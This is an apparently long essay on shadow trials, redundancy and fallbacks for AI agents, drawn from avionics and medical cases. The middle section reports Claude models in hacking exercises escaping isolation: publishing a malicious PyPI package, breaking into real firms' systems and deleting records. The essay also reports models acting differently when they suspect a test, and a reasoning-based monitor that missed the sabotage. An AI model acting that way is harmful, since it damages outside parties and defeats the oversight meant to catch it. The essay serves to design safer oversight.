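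Shadow operation is a good way to count needless alarms. In 1982, Piedmont Airlines carried a TCAS prototype for about 900 hours on scheduled passenger flights, with its display hidden from the pilots. Industry observers flew along, and analysts used the recordings to judge how often the system gave instructions and whether those instructions were suitable. In 1987, Piedmont flew an improved version for about 1,200 hours. The pilots could now see the display and follow its instructions, and they filled in a questionnaire after each alert.

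United and Northwest then flew about 4,500 more hours with near-production equipment. Almost everyone involved in the trials concluded that TCAS was safe and ready for wider use. The Flight Safety Foundation (1993) quotes an early finding that TCAS "operates harmoniously" with air traffic.

Wider use showed that this was too optimistic. Studies of radar data had found that, in 90% of cases, an aircraft needed to move less than 300 feet up or down to follow an instruction safely. The studies had not calculated how far a pilot would move the aircraft on hearing an alarm. In service, pilots often moved much farther than necessary, which disrupted air traffic controllers' work. The Flight Safety Foundation (1992) reported that an interim study had found TCAS incompatible with some control procedures. Designers later changed the system's logic, displays and training to reduce the number of instructions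 and the size of the maneuvers.

### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals often call shadow operation a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one that caught a serious fault in a model. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. On older images that the team had held back for testing, it had an AUC of 0.90, meaning a 90% chance of ranking a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above a randomly chosen unobstructed one. Random guessing would score 0.50.

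From August to December 2020, researchers ran the model on new patients and kept its predictions from the clinical team. Its score fell to 0.50, and it classified all 523 kidneys as obstructed. The researchers first suspected that differences between the patients explained the drop, since the new patients were younger and had more obstructions on the right side. Correcting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the image format. The original images were processed JPEG files, and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEG, the score rose to about 0.85.

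Kwong and colleagues had used the trial to repair the model, so the trial's results were no longer an independent test. They therefore retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, in which it scored about 0.91. The model still gave false alarms for nearly half of the unobstructed kidneys, partly because the team had set it to miss as few obstructions as possible.

More recently, *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a system of several language-model agents that divide up a task could find the side effects of certain cancer drugs in doctors' notes. On 263 older notes, the system's F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.92 for current side effects. When it ran silently on 884 new notes over three months in 2025, it scored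 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The researchers calculated the old and new scores slightly differently, but they had expected some decline because writing habits and the mix of patients change over time.

They then ran a randomized study in which 17 research staff reviewed notes with and without the system's help. With help, the median time per note fell from 428 seconds to 242, and the staff agreed with each other much more often. More of their answers were correct in every detail, but their severity grades were not clearly more accurate. The system may have drawn them toward the same answers, including some wrong ones. The silent trial could not have shown this because nobody was looking at the output.

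Silent trials work best when the outcome later shows whether the system was right. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. At each of 1,052 admissions, a model predicted how long the patient would stay, and the researchers waited to learn the actual length of stay.

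A choice of treatment is harder to check than a prediction. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* compared a language model's choices of antibiotic with doctors' choices in 493 past admissions. The model's choices followed prescribing guidelines more often. But they were never used to treat the patients, so nobody knows how the patients would have done on them, and the paper warns against treating the result as evidence of safety. An agent that acts is more like a system that chooses treatments than one that predicts hospital stays.

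### Why agreement can mislead

A high rate of agreement may reflect how easy most cases are. If a firm's clerks approve 95% of refund requests, a system that approves everything will agree with them 95% of the time and catch no fraud. The firm can easily detect this by looking separately at the requests its clerks refused.

Shadow operation is also limited because the system meets only the situations its human operator creates. If driving software runs in shadow while a careful person keeps the car near the middle of the lane, the software is rarely tested on what to do when the car has drifted toward the edge. Once the software is steering, its own small errors will move the car toward the edge.

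Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much this can matter for a system trained to imitate an expert. Suppose a task has T steps, and the system makes an error on a fraction e of them while the expert is in control. If an error affected only the step on which it occurred, the expected number of errors would be T × e. But when the system is in control, one error can lead to a situation that the expert never got into, where the measured error rate no longer applies. At worst, the system gets every later step wrong too. Ross and Bagnell proved that the cost can then be as high as T² × e. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001:

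errors that do not compound: 100 × 0.001 = 0.1

worst case with compounding: 100 × 100 × 0.001 = 10

The worst case occurs if all the errors fall on the first step. An average rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean a 10% chance of an error on the first step and none afterwards. If that first error ruins all 100 steps, the expected number of errors is 10% of 100, or 10. If the risk is the same at every step, the expected number is about 5, because the first error comes, on average, about halfway through the task and ruins only the steps that remain.

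Many systems do much better than this because they can recover. The feedback in the F-8's more advanced modes helped steady the airplane after a disturbance, and a coding agent can run a test, see that it fails and correct its own mistake. But a shadow run gives little information about recovery, because the human operator has usually prevented the situations that require it. Introducing artificial problems can help, as it did in the F-8's sensor experiment. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* similarly calls for tests on deliberately difficult images before a system moves beyond shadow operation.

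AI agents are particularly hard to test in shadow because they work in many steps. Suppose an agent runs in shadow while an engineer repairs a failing server. The agent proposes restarting the database, but the engineer frees some disk space instead and the server recovers. The agent's next step starts from the engineer's repair, and nobody learns what the restart would have done. The company can compare the agent with the engineer one step at a time, but that doesn't show how the agent's errors would compound. To see that, it has to let the agent continue in a copy of the server, which is a simulation.

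Agents also have to act to get information. The F-8's sensors sent their signals to the computer automatically, but an agent opens web pages, runs searches and queries databases. Those requests reach real systems even if the agent's owner blocks all its other actions.

### When a model recognizes a test

The F-8's formula for pitch gave the same answer whether or not the computer was connected to the actuators, but a language model's behavior can depend on signs that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. The same year, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models were less likely to break rules covertly when they were aware they were being tested. A model that does well in such a test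 may therefore behave worse in real use.

The bias can also run the other way, because a model may do things on a system it believes is simulated that it would refuse to do on a real one. In 2026, Anthropic tested several Claude models in a staged hacking exercise based on a real incident. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in that incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about using the 30% figure to predict how they would act on real systems.

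Shadow operation gives an agent fewer signs that it is being tested than an invented scenario does, because the work is real. This advantage shrinks when the agent starts to act. If it sends an email that never arrives, or deletes a file that is still there a moment later, it has evidence that its actions have no effect.

### Simulations connected to the real world

The incident behind that exercise was one of four that Anthropic analyzed in September 2026 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each, a Claude model was trying to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's computers. An outside partner had built these exercises. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

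Mythos 5 planned to reach its target through PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. It spent hundreds of steps trying to register an account, at one point looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It eventually published a malicious package there. Fifteen outside systems, all apparently run by security firms that scan new software, installed the package. One leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

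In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica and broke into other organizations' accounts. It stopped when it identified its mistake. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

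Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of these cases in July, when the company said the models seemed to have mistaken real targets for part of the simulation. Anthropic now thinks this explanation relied too much on the models' written reasoning. When copies of Mythos 5 were shown each piece of evidence from the incident separately, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence at only about 1% of its steps.

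That comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the copies lacked the earlier context, which included an assurance that there was no internet access. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. Anthropic replayed the moment at which Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the target was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. It abandoned the original route only when a message explicitly said that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

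Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned task. It also believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. That seems right, so people who run such tests should check the isolation themselves instead of relying on the instructions they give the model. Before a test begins, an engineer can try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment, give the agent login details that work nowhere else, and have a separate system block and record any outgoing traffic.

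Someone also has to examine the records well enough to notice a breach. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident, which had happened in January. The company found it in August while collecting transcripts for an outside investigator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic also tested a monitor that looks for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model reasoned that the internet was simulated, which led the monitor to the same conclusion.

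## Redundancy: several channels, and how they fail together

A monitor that relies on the reasoning of the model it checks can share that model's mistakes. Aircraft designers face the same problem when they use one computer to guard against the failure of another. They rely on redundancy, using several channels that can each do the full job, so that one can fail without loss of function. A channel is a complete path from input to command, usually a computer with its own power supply and sensor connections. Redundancy works only if the channels don't all fail at once, but a single problem, such as overheating or a mistake in shared software, can make several fail together. This is called a common-cause failure.

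### Combining the channels

In majority voting, three channels each calculate an answer, and the system acts on the answer that at least two of them share. This suits yes-or-no answers. Sensor readings and commands to the control surfaces are numbers that rarely match exactly, so designers often use mid-value selection instead, which takes the middle of the three values. Suppose an aircraft is 200 feet above the ground. Two of its radio altimeters read 198 and 203 feet, and the third has failed and reads 500. The middle value is 203 feet, which is nearly right, while the average would be about 300.

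With only two channels, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which channel is at fault. Airbus still uses pairs in its command-and-monitor computers, where one half calculates the command and the other half checks it. If the two differ by more than a set threshold for long enough, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001) explains that engineers must set the threshold wide enough to allow for small differences in timing and sensor accuracy, but tight enough that the aircraft can tolerate any error below it.

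### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose each of three channels fails with probability 0.01 during a flight, and the failures are independent. A majority vote fails if two or three channels fail:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

This is more than 30 times better than a single channel. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that hits all three at once. Each channel still fails with probability 0.01, but 0.001 of that is shared and 0.009 is its own:

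0.001 + 3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.0012

The vote now fails about four times as often, almost entirely because of the shared cause. Adding channels barely helps:

| Channels | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0010 |

Adding channels cannot bring the last column below 0.001. Once a system has three channels, its designers usually gain more by removing shared causes of failure than by adding a fourth or fifth channel.

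### Three computers in the F-8

NASA's engineers disagreed about whether the F-8 should have several digital computers. According to Tomayko, engineers at the agency's Langley Research Center in Virginia wanted Phase II to use one very reliable computer, as Apollo had. Their position was reasonable, because the Apollo computer had never failed in flight during Phase I, and a single computer needs no extra software to synchronize it with others or to choose between their outputs.

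The F-8 team in California thought that airlines and other operators could not afford a single computer that was reliable enough, and it wanted to learn how to manage several. It proposed two computers as a compromise. The plan changed to three when the Space Shuttle program promised money for the work.

The three computers were IBM AP-101s, the type the Shuttle would use, and they ran the same program in a 20-millisecond cycle. In each cycle, they tried up to three times to synchronize. If one fell out of step, the others carried on without it. They used the middle value when three sensors were working, or the average when only two were. Getting the computers to work together took more effort than the engineers had expected. In January 1976, for example, the team lost two weeks because a software release failed to synchronize them.

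The hardware was worse. IBM had predicted that each machine would run for 5,494 hours between failures. By the middle of 1975, the first seven had had 19 faults and were averaging 204 hours. The layers of their circuit boards were separating because the manufacturers had thinned a coating fluid to make it easier to spread. In April 1977, after IBM had rebuilt all the machines, the first five averaged only 354 hours.

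Redundancy magnifies an error like this in the predicted failure rate. If failures are independent, the chance of losing two of three computers on a one-hour flight is roughly three times the square of the chance of losing a particular one. That is about 1 in 10 million at the predicted rate and about 1 in 42,000 at the actual rate. The computers failed about 16 times as often as IBM had predicted, so the F-8 was about 240 times as likely to lose two of them as the prediction implied.

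The first failure in the air came on the second flight of Phase II, on September 17, 1976. Krier had climbed to about 40,000 feet at supersonic speed. He switched off the afterburner, and within a second a light showed that Channel A had failed. He landed using the other two computers. NASA then stopped the flights for four months while IBM rebuilt the computers. On the next flight, the same computer, in the same position, failed under almost the same conditions. It made 19 restart attempts before it stopped.

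In both cases, the system identified the failure in under 300 milliseconds, the control surfaces made no unexpected movement, and Krier noticed no change in the airplane's handling. Two other computers failed in flight later in 1977. The digital system as a whole never failed during Phase II, which lasted until 1985.

That is good evidence that three unreliable computers can make a dependable system when they fail one at a time. It is weaker evidence about shared faults. All the machines came from the same production line, and each of the three in the airplane failed at some point during the tests and flight of September 1976, but they didn't fail together.

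The engineers had also considered lightning, which could disturb every channel at once. General Electric sent weak pulses with the waveform of a lightning strike through the airframe, scaled up the results, and predicted some damage but no failure of the whole system. For Phase II, it later advised staying away from thunderstorms.

### Different computers in the A320 and 777

Because the F-8's three computers ran the same program, one programming error could have stopped them all and left Krier with the analog backup. Airliner designers reduced the risk of such shared faults by building redundant channels differently, an approach called dissimilarity.

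Briere and colleagues, who worked on the Airbus system at Aerospatiale, describe the A320's five main flight-control computers. Two are ELACs, which control the elevators and ailerons; their software was behind a recall of A320s in 2025. The other three are SECs, which control the elevators and the spoilers, panels on top of the wing. Thomson-CSF built the ELACs around the 68010 microprocessor, and a separate team built the SECs around the 80186. Each computer has a command half and a monitor half with different software, so the A320 carries four software packages where one could have been enough. Any one of the five computers can fly the aircraft. They sit in three places, and the cables to the control surfaces follow different routes, so that a burst engine is less likely to disable everything.

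The Boeing 777 relies more on voting. It has three primary flight computers, each with three processing "lanes" (Bartley, 2001, *Boeing B-777*). The lanes in each computer check one another. Each computer then compares its command with those of the other two and sends out the middle value, so the electronics that drive the control surfaces receive the same command from all three.

Bartley, a Boeing engineer, calls the nine lanes identical, presumably meaning that they do the same job. A commentary published by the University of Bielefeld reports that Boeing compiled one program for three different microprocessors, after first planning to write it in three programming languages. Using different processors protects against a flaw in one type, but a mistake in the program would be in all nine lanes. The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) reports that Boeing abandoned a conservative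 development strategy for the control system as it hurried to meet its delivery date. The final version of the main software arrived 11 months late.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Boeing's original plan assumed that separately written programs would have different faults. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the stronger assumption that such programs fail independently. Some engineers had used that assumption to argue that each program could be less reliable than usual because voting would make up the difference, and one suggestion was to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

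Hardware failures can be nearly independent because parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the same isn't automatically true of software. A design fault is present from the start and takes effect whenever a certain input arrives. If two programs have the same fault, that input makes both fail.

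Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and it had to check 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

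Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed together. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, when about two would have been expected from their separate failure rates. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

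Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because a computer's precision is limited. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and tested for only one of these.

#### Replies in defense of dissimilar design

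Knight and Leveson tested one small problem and claimed that a vote among versions may be less reliable than a calculation based on independent failures would suggest. They did not conclude that multiple versions are useless, and a vote can still be better than a single program.

A recent repeat of the experiment supports them on both points. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents in 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200 entry tests. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs had failures, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those 121 pairs, the two programs came from different agent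 products.

Most of the faulty programs had the same geometry error. To find the smallest circle containing three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much too big.

Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. But much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of the failures. At the 95th percentile, failures only fell from 429 to 419. If the programs had failed independently, a vote of three would have averaged less than one failure in the whole million.

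The results also lend some support to Langley's preference for one reliable channel. OpenAI's Codex wrote 11 programs that passed the entry tests, and none of them failed even once, so any of them alone would have beaten the average vote. But nobody could have known this without the million tests and a reference program to supply the right answers.

*Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, 2006) describes two cases in airline service where an aircraft lost every computer of one type, at least temporarily. An A320 lost both ELACs when its air conditioning failed and the temperature rose. One batch of ELACs contained a component that could not withstand the specified temperature. On an A340, a strange failure in a single component temporarily disabled all three primary computers. In both cases, having a second type of computer helped keep the flight controls available. Two cases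 in more than 40 million flight hours is not many, but either could have been very serious if every computer had been of the same type.

These examples concern hardware, where it is easier to be sure that two designs differ. Even there, Traverse and colleagues found that separate teams no longer guaranteed different parts, because with fewer component suppliers, teams choosing independently had become more likely to pick the same parts. Airbus now has the teams agree to choose different ones.

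Airbus also avoids the argument that Knight and Leveson criticized. Briere and colleagues write that dissimilarity is an extra precaution and does not reduce the effort needed to ensure the quality of each program. This seems the best way to use dissimilarity, because the designers can benefit from differences between the channels without having to prove how large the benefit is.

### Qantas flight 72

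On October 7, 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet. It had three air data inertial reference units, which supply the flight-control computers with measurements such as speed and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. One of the three began sending brief, wildly wrong values, called spikes. Two minutes later, the flight-control computers responded to spikes in the angle of attack by pushing the nose down, as the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes in *In-flight upset* (2011).

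The command lasted less than two seconds. According to FlightGlobal, it threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt to the ceiling, and a milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured.

The other two units had not failed, so simple mid-value selection would have discarded the spikes. The Airbus algorithm was more complicated and worked well in nearly all situations. It could not handle several spikes from one unit that came 1.2 seconds apart, according to an ATSB summary reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*. The faulty unit had also failed to detect that its own data were wrong. In more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s, this was the only known case in which the weakness led to a pitch-down.

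The aircraft had spare data units, spare computers and a monitor in each computer. None of them prevented the accident, because the weakness was in the method for combining the three units' data. With a design mistake like this, more computers running the same algorithm will produce the same wrong output. Separately written software won't help either if the programmers all correctly follow the same flawed specification. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm so that bad data from any one unit cannot affect it.

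### What a second channel for an agent could be

An AI agent's output is often hard to vote on. The F-8's computers produced numbers, and two correct commands were always close together. Two agents might fix the same software fault in different but correct ways, and two emails have no middle value. Voting can work when there are only a few possible answers, such as whether to approve a refund. For most other actions, the command-and-monitor arrangement fits better, with one channel proposing an action and another checking it.

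The checker could be a second copy of the agent's model, a model from another developer, conventional code or a person. A copy is the cheapest option and the most likely to share the agent's mistakes. Conventional code can enforce an exact rule, such as never refunding more than the customer paid, and it cannot misread an email as a model might. But it can't judge whether the customer deserves the refund. If an AI agent wrote the code, the code may also contain that agent's misunderstanding of the instructions, as many of the programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment did.

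People probably share fewer of a model's mistakes, but they get tired and trusting. The testers in Anthropic's trial missed most of the dangerous commands. A person who sees only the agent's summary of its work also depends on the agent for information.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

A model from another developer looks like a good compromise, because it can judge the same material as the agent but was trained differently. How different such models really are has to be measured. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Their data included the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 on another.

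They measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This is the right measure for a vote, because two different wrong answers at least produce a visible disagreement. On the first leaderboard, models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

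Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. This is a problem for anyone building a checker, because they would most like to use the best models. In an extreme case, two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

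Other work has found similar patterns outside multiple-choice tests. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had groups of ten AI agents make forecasts, and measured ρ, the average correlation between two agents' errors. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent forecasters the group is worth:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

For ten agents running the same model, the correlation ρ was 0.68, so the group was equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. For ten agents running different models, ρ was 0.40 and the equivalent was about 2.2. As the number of agents grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so with ρ at 0.40 even a thousand agents would be equivalent to only about 2.5 independent forecasters. The market of ten same-model agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right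 70.2% of the time.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports still higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are. When an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned separately. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

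A slightly changed copy of a model adds little redundancy. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), researchers trained two AI judges from the same base model by the same procedure, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. Adding the second judge raised the effective size of the panel by only 0.11, where a fully independent judge would have added about 1. The researchers also looked at 319 items on which the majority of a larger panel was wrong. In 150 of them, removing one cluster of similar judges would have made the majority right, which shows how a group of similar models can outvote better judgment. But this count covers only the panel's mistakes, and removing the same judges could have made some of its correct answers wrong.

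Even adding a different kind of AI judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and specialized decision models grade work against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the decision models. The cause could be shared training habits or unwritten conventions that the human graders followed.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expected. If some questions are simply hard, even unrelated models will fail on them together. The result also depends on which models and questions the researchers include. This is a fair objection to the claim that AI developers have made their models too similar, but the point about hard questions matters less to someone relying on a checker. Knight and Leveson wrote of their programs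 that failures on the same input matter in operation whatever their cause. The choice of models and questions does matter in practice, because a correlation measured on exam questions may not hold for an agent that pays invoices.

### Models that check models

A bad action gets through if the agent makes a mistake and the checker misses it:

chance of a bad action = chance the agent errs × chance the checker misses that error

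Suppose the agent is wrong once in 100 actions, and the checker misses 10% of errors on a general test. If their errors were independent, one action in 1,000 would be wrong and get through. But if the checker shares many of the agent's blind spots and misses half of the agent's errors, five in 1,000 would get through, and you couldn't tell this from the checker's score on the general test.

Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model to grade others. The grader gave weaker models higher scores than they deserved, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The inflation was often greatest for models from the same company as the grader. The grader also marked down better models when they correctly answered questions it had gotten wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend using known correct answers to calibrate each combination of model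 and grader.

For an agent, this means testing the checker on the agent's own mistakes. A shadow trial is a good source of them, and engineers can add others deliberately. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that an audit should measure how models behave and compare the result with actual failures. The fact that a different company made the checker is weak evidence that it will catch what the agent misses. A less accurate checker may catch more of the agent's errors than the best model on the market.

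An agent and its checker also need different sources of information. If both read a web page with a false bank account number, they may both approve the payment, even if their models are very different. A checker that looks up the supplier's account in the company's own records has a much better chance of noticing the error. Anthropic's sabotage monitor lacked this kind of separation.

When an agent and its checker disagree, there is no third channel to settle it, so it is usually safest to stop the action. An A320 computer that disconnects itself has four others to take over, but a firm with one agent and one checker has to decide in advance who or what will finish the job.

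## Fallback: what takes over when the system is wrong

A fallback may do much less than the system it replaces. Tomayko distinguishes a redundant system, which keeps full function after a failure, from a backup, which provides safety without full function. When one of the F-8's three computers failed in 1976, the other two flew the airplane as before. If all three had failed, Krier could still have flown home on the analog backup, but the airplane would have handled less well.

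The Apollo lunar module shows how little a fallback may need to do. Weight limits ruled out a second full guidance computer, so NASA ordered a small backup computer. Engineers first wanted it to guide a crippled lander to the command module. They later settled for having it get the lander into lunar orbit, where the command module, which had better guidance programs, could find and collect the two astronauts.

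For a fallback to work, something must detect the fault and pass control to the fallback, which needs a safe state to aim for and enough time to get there:

time to detect + time to switch + time to reach safety < time until serious harm

### The F-8's analog backup

In Phase I, the F-8's backup was a set of three analog computers, with batteries that could run them for an hour. They took over automatically if the digital computer detected its own failure, lost power or received contradictory inputs, such as positive and negative trim at once. The pilot could also switch to them with a paddle on the stick. The mission rules called for switching after "any digital fly-by-wire abnormality", so he did not have to diagnose the fault first.

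Some faults clear by themselves. The computer on the first lunar lander restarted during the descent, and the landing went ahead. Draper Laboratory, which wrote the F-8's software, wanted to allow three restarts before the backup took over. But three restarts could take up to a second, and an F-8 at 500 knots covers about 840 feet in that time. The engineers changed the rule so that the backup took over after one failed restart.

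Switching to the backup could itself be dangerous. If the digital system was holding the stabilizer at 5 degrees and the backup started from zero, the surface would jump by 5 degrees. To prevent this, a circuit in each axis tracked the digital system's commands, and the backup started from the latest values. The method wasn't perfect, since Tomayko mentions "the usual momentary transient" on a flight in 1973.

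Similarly, if an AI agent stops halfway through repairing a server, the engineer who takes over has to know which commands it has already run. A log that the agent's software writes automatically is safer than a summary by the agent, which may leave out the step that went wrong.

The F-8's pilots engaged the backup at least once per flight, and they did not take off if it failed its self-test in any axis. Under this rule, a faulty part in the backup delayed one flight by three days in June 1972, and a failed self-test helped ground the airplane that October. But without the tests, the team might have discovered these faults only when the digital system failed.

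One unplanned switch came on April 6, 1973. Three seconds before touchdown, the roll control dropped into its simplest mode. Krier had to move the stick much more in the 35-knot wind, which lowered the hydraulic pressure so much that the whole system switched to the backup as the wheels touched the runway, even though the digital computer had not failed. An engineer, James Craft, later reproduced the pressure drop and suggested a bigger pump or a higher engine speed on approach. The backup had its own computers and batteries, but it still needed hydraulic pressure to move the control surfaces, so it could not have helped if all pressure had been lost.

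In Phase II, with three digital computers on board, the engineers changed the rules so that pilots would switch systems less readily. After a failure, the pilot first tried a reset. If that did not work, he flew home on whichever system he was already using, unless he was using the backup and the backup was at fault. That is why Krier stayed with his two remaining computers in 1976, which still worked, instead of switching to the backup, which handled worse.

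### The dispute over mechanical backup

While NASA was converting the F-8, the Air Force was fitting analog fly-by-wire to an F-4 fighter and keeping the mechanical controls as a backup. The F-4 flew first, on April 29, 1972. This disappointed the NASA team until they learned that it had taken off on its mechanical controls and switched to the electronic system in level flight. NASA had already rejected that approach because Calvin Jarvis's team thought it would let engineers avoid the real problems of fly-by-wire.

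NASA's argument made sense for a research program. A control system has the least room for error during takeoff and landing, and the F-4's first flight provided no evidence about either. But an airline's purpose is to transport passengers, and it has no reason to remove a backup so that its engineers can learn more.

In a 1993 report for the FAA that Tomayko quotes, the computer scientist John Rushby doubted that anyone could show complex software to be as reliable as an airliner requires. He therefore argued for keeping a backup based on a quite different technology, which for an airliner probably meant a mechanical system with "stout cables" between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces.

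Tomayko replies that digital flight controls had worked reliably for 35 years by the time he wrote. That record is reassuring, but it does not answer Rushby's question about what engineers could show before a new system entered service, because the reliability of earlier software is little evidence that the next program is free of mistakes.

Airliner builders took a middle course. The A320 kept mechanical control of the rudder and pitch trim, and the 777 kept cables to a few surfaces. These links let pilots keep the aircraft steady while they tried to restore the computers. On the later A380, Airbus replaced the mechanical backup with a separate electrical one but kept the principle that the last resort should not depend on the main computers.

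Cables are also a useful fallback only if a person can fly the aircraft with them. Designers made the B-2 bomber naturally unstable because computers could make the constant corrections that kept it in the air. This improved performance, but cables could no longer serve as a fallback because a pilot using them could not make those corrections.

A company can also lose its fallback by cutting staff and taking on more work. If 20 clerks process 2,000 claims a day and an agent takes over, the clerks can step back in when it fails. If the company then keeps only three clerks and lets the volume grow to 20,000 claims a day, three clerks can't take over all the work. The company may still have a limited fallback like the lunar module's, in which the clerks handle only urgent claims and the rest wait, but it has to plan this before the agent fails.

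#### A backup inside the same computers

The F-8's three digital computers all ran the same program, so one error could stop them all. NASA later used the aircraft to test whether simple software could take over in that case, replacing the separate backup hardware. Dwain Deets, Kenneth Szalai and Wilton Lock, working with Draper, stored a basic control program called REBUS (resident backup software) in each computer's memory. A small external device monitored the computers for alarms. If all three raised alarms close together, the device treated this as a shared software fault and transferred control to REBUS in less than 200 milliseconds.

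The pilot Edward Schneider first tested REBUS on July 23, 1984. He checked the analog backup beforehand so that he could切 switch to it if REBUS failed. Over six flights, REBUS took control 22 times, six of them during maneuvers that pressed the pilot into the seat, and it flew the airplane for almost four hours. The airplane handled better with REBUS than with the analog backup, though not as well as with the main software. Szalai recalled that few people had believed in the idea before the flights.

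The engineers caused these faults deliberately, by making the software write to protected memory. The flights are therefore good evidence that the switch worked once an alarm had sounded. They are weaker evidence about errors that set off no alarm, such as when a program runs normally but calculates the wrong command. AI agents often fail this way. An agent that pays the wrong supplier may report the task as complete, even though its software never crashed.

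### Guards and the Simplex design

To catch that kind of error, something has to check what the system is about to do. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes the Simplex design, in which a complex controller normally runs the system and a checker switches to a simple backup controller before the system reaches a state from which the backup could not recover. The checker is a guard, meaning a simple, separately built check that can block a command or switch to the fallback.

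Suppose a test vehicle under experimental software is driving toward a wall at 20 meters per second. The backup can only brake, at 5 meters per second squared, and the guard checks the vehicle every half second. The distance it must keep free is:

speed × checking interval + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 20 × 0.5 + 400 ÷ 10 = 50 meters

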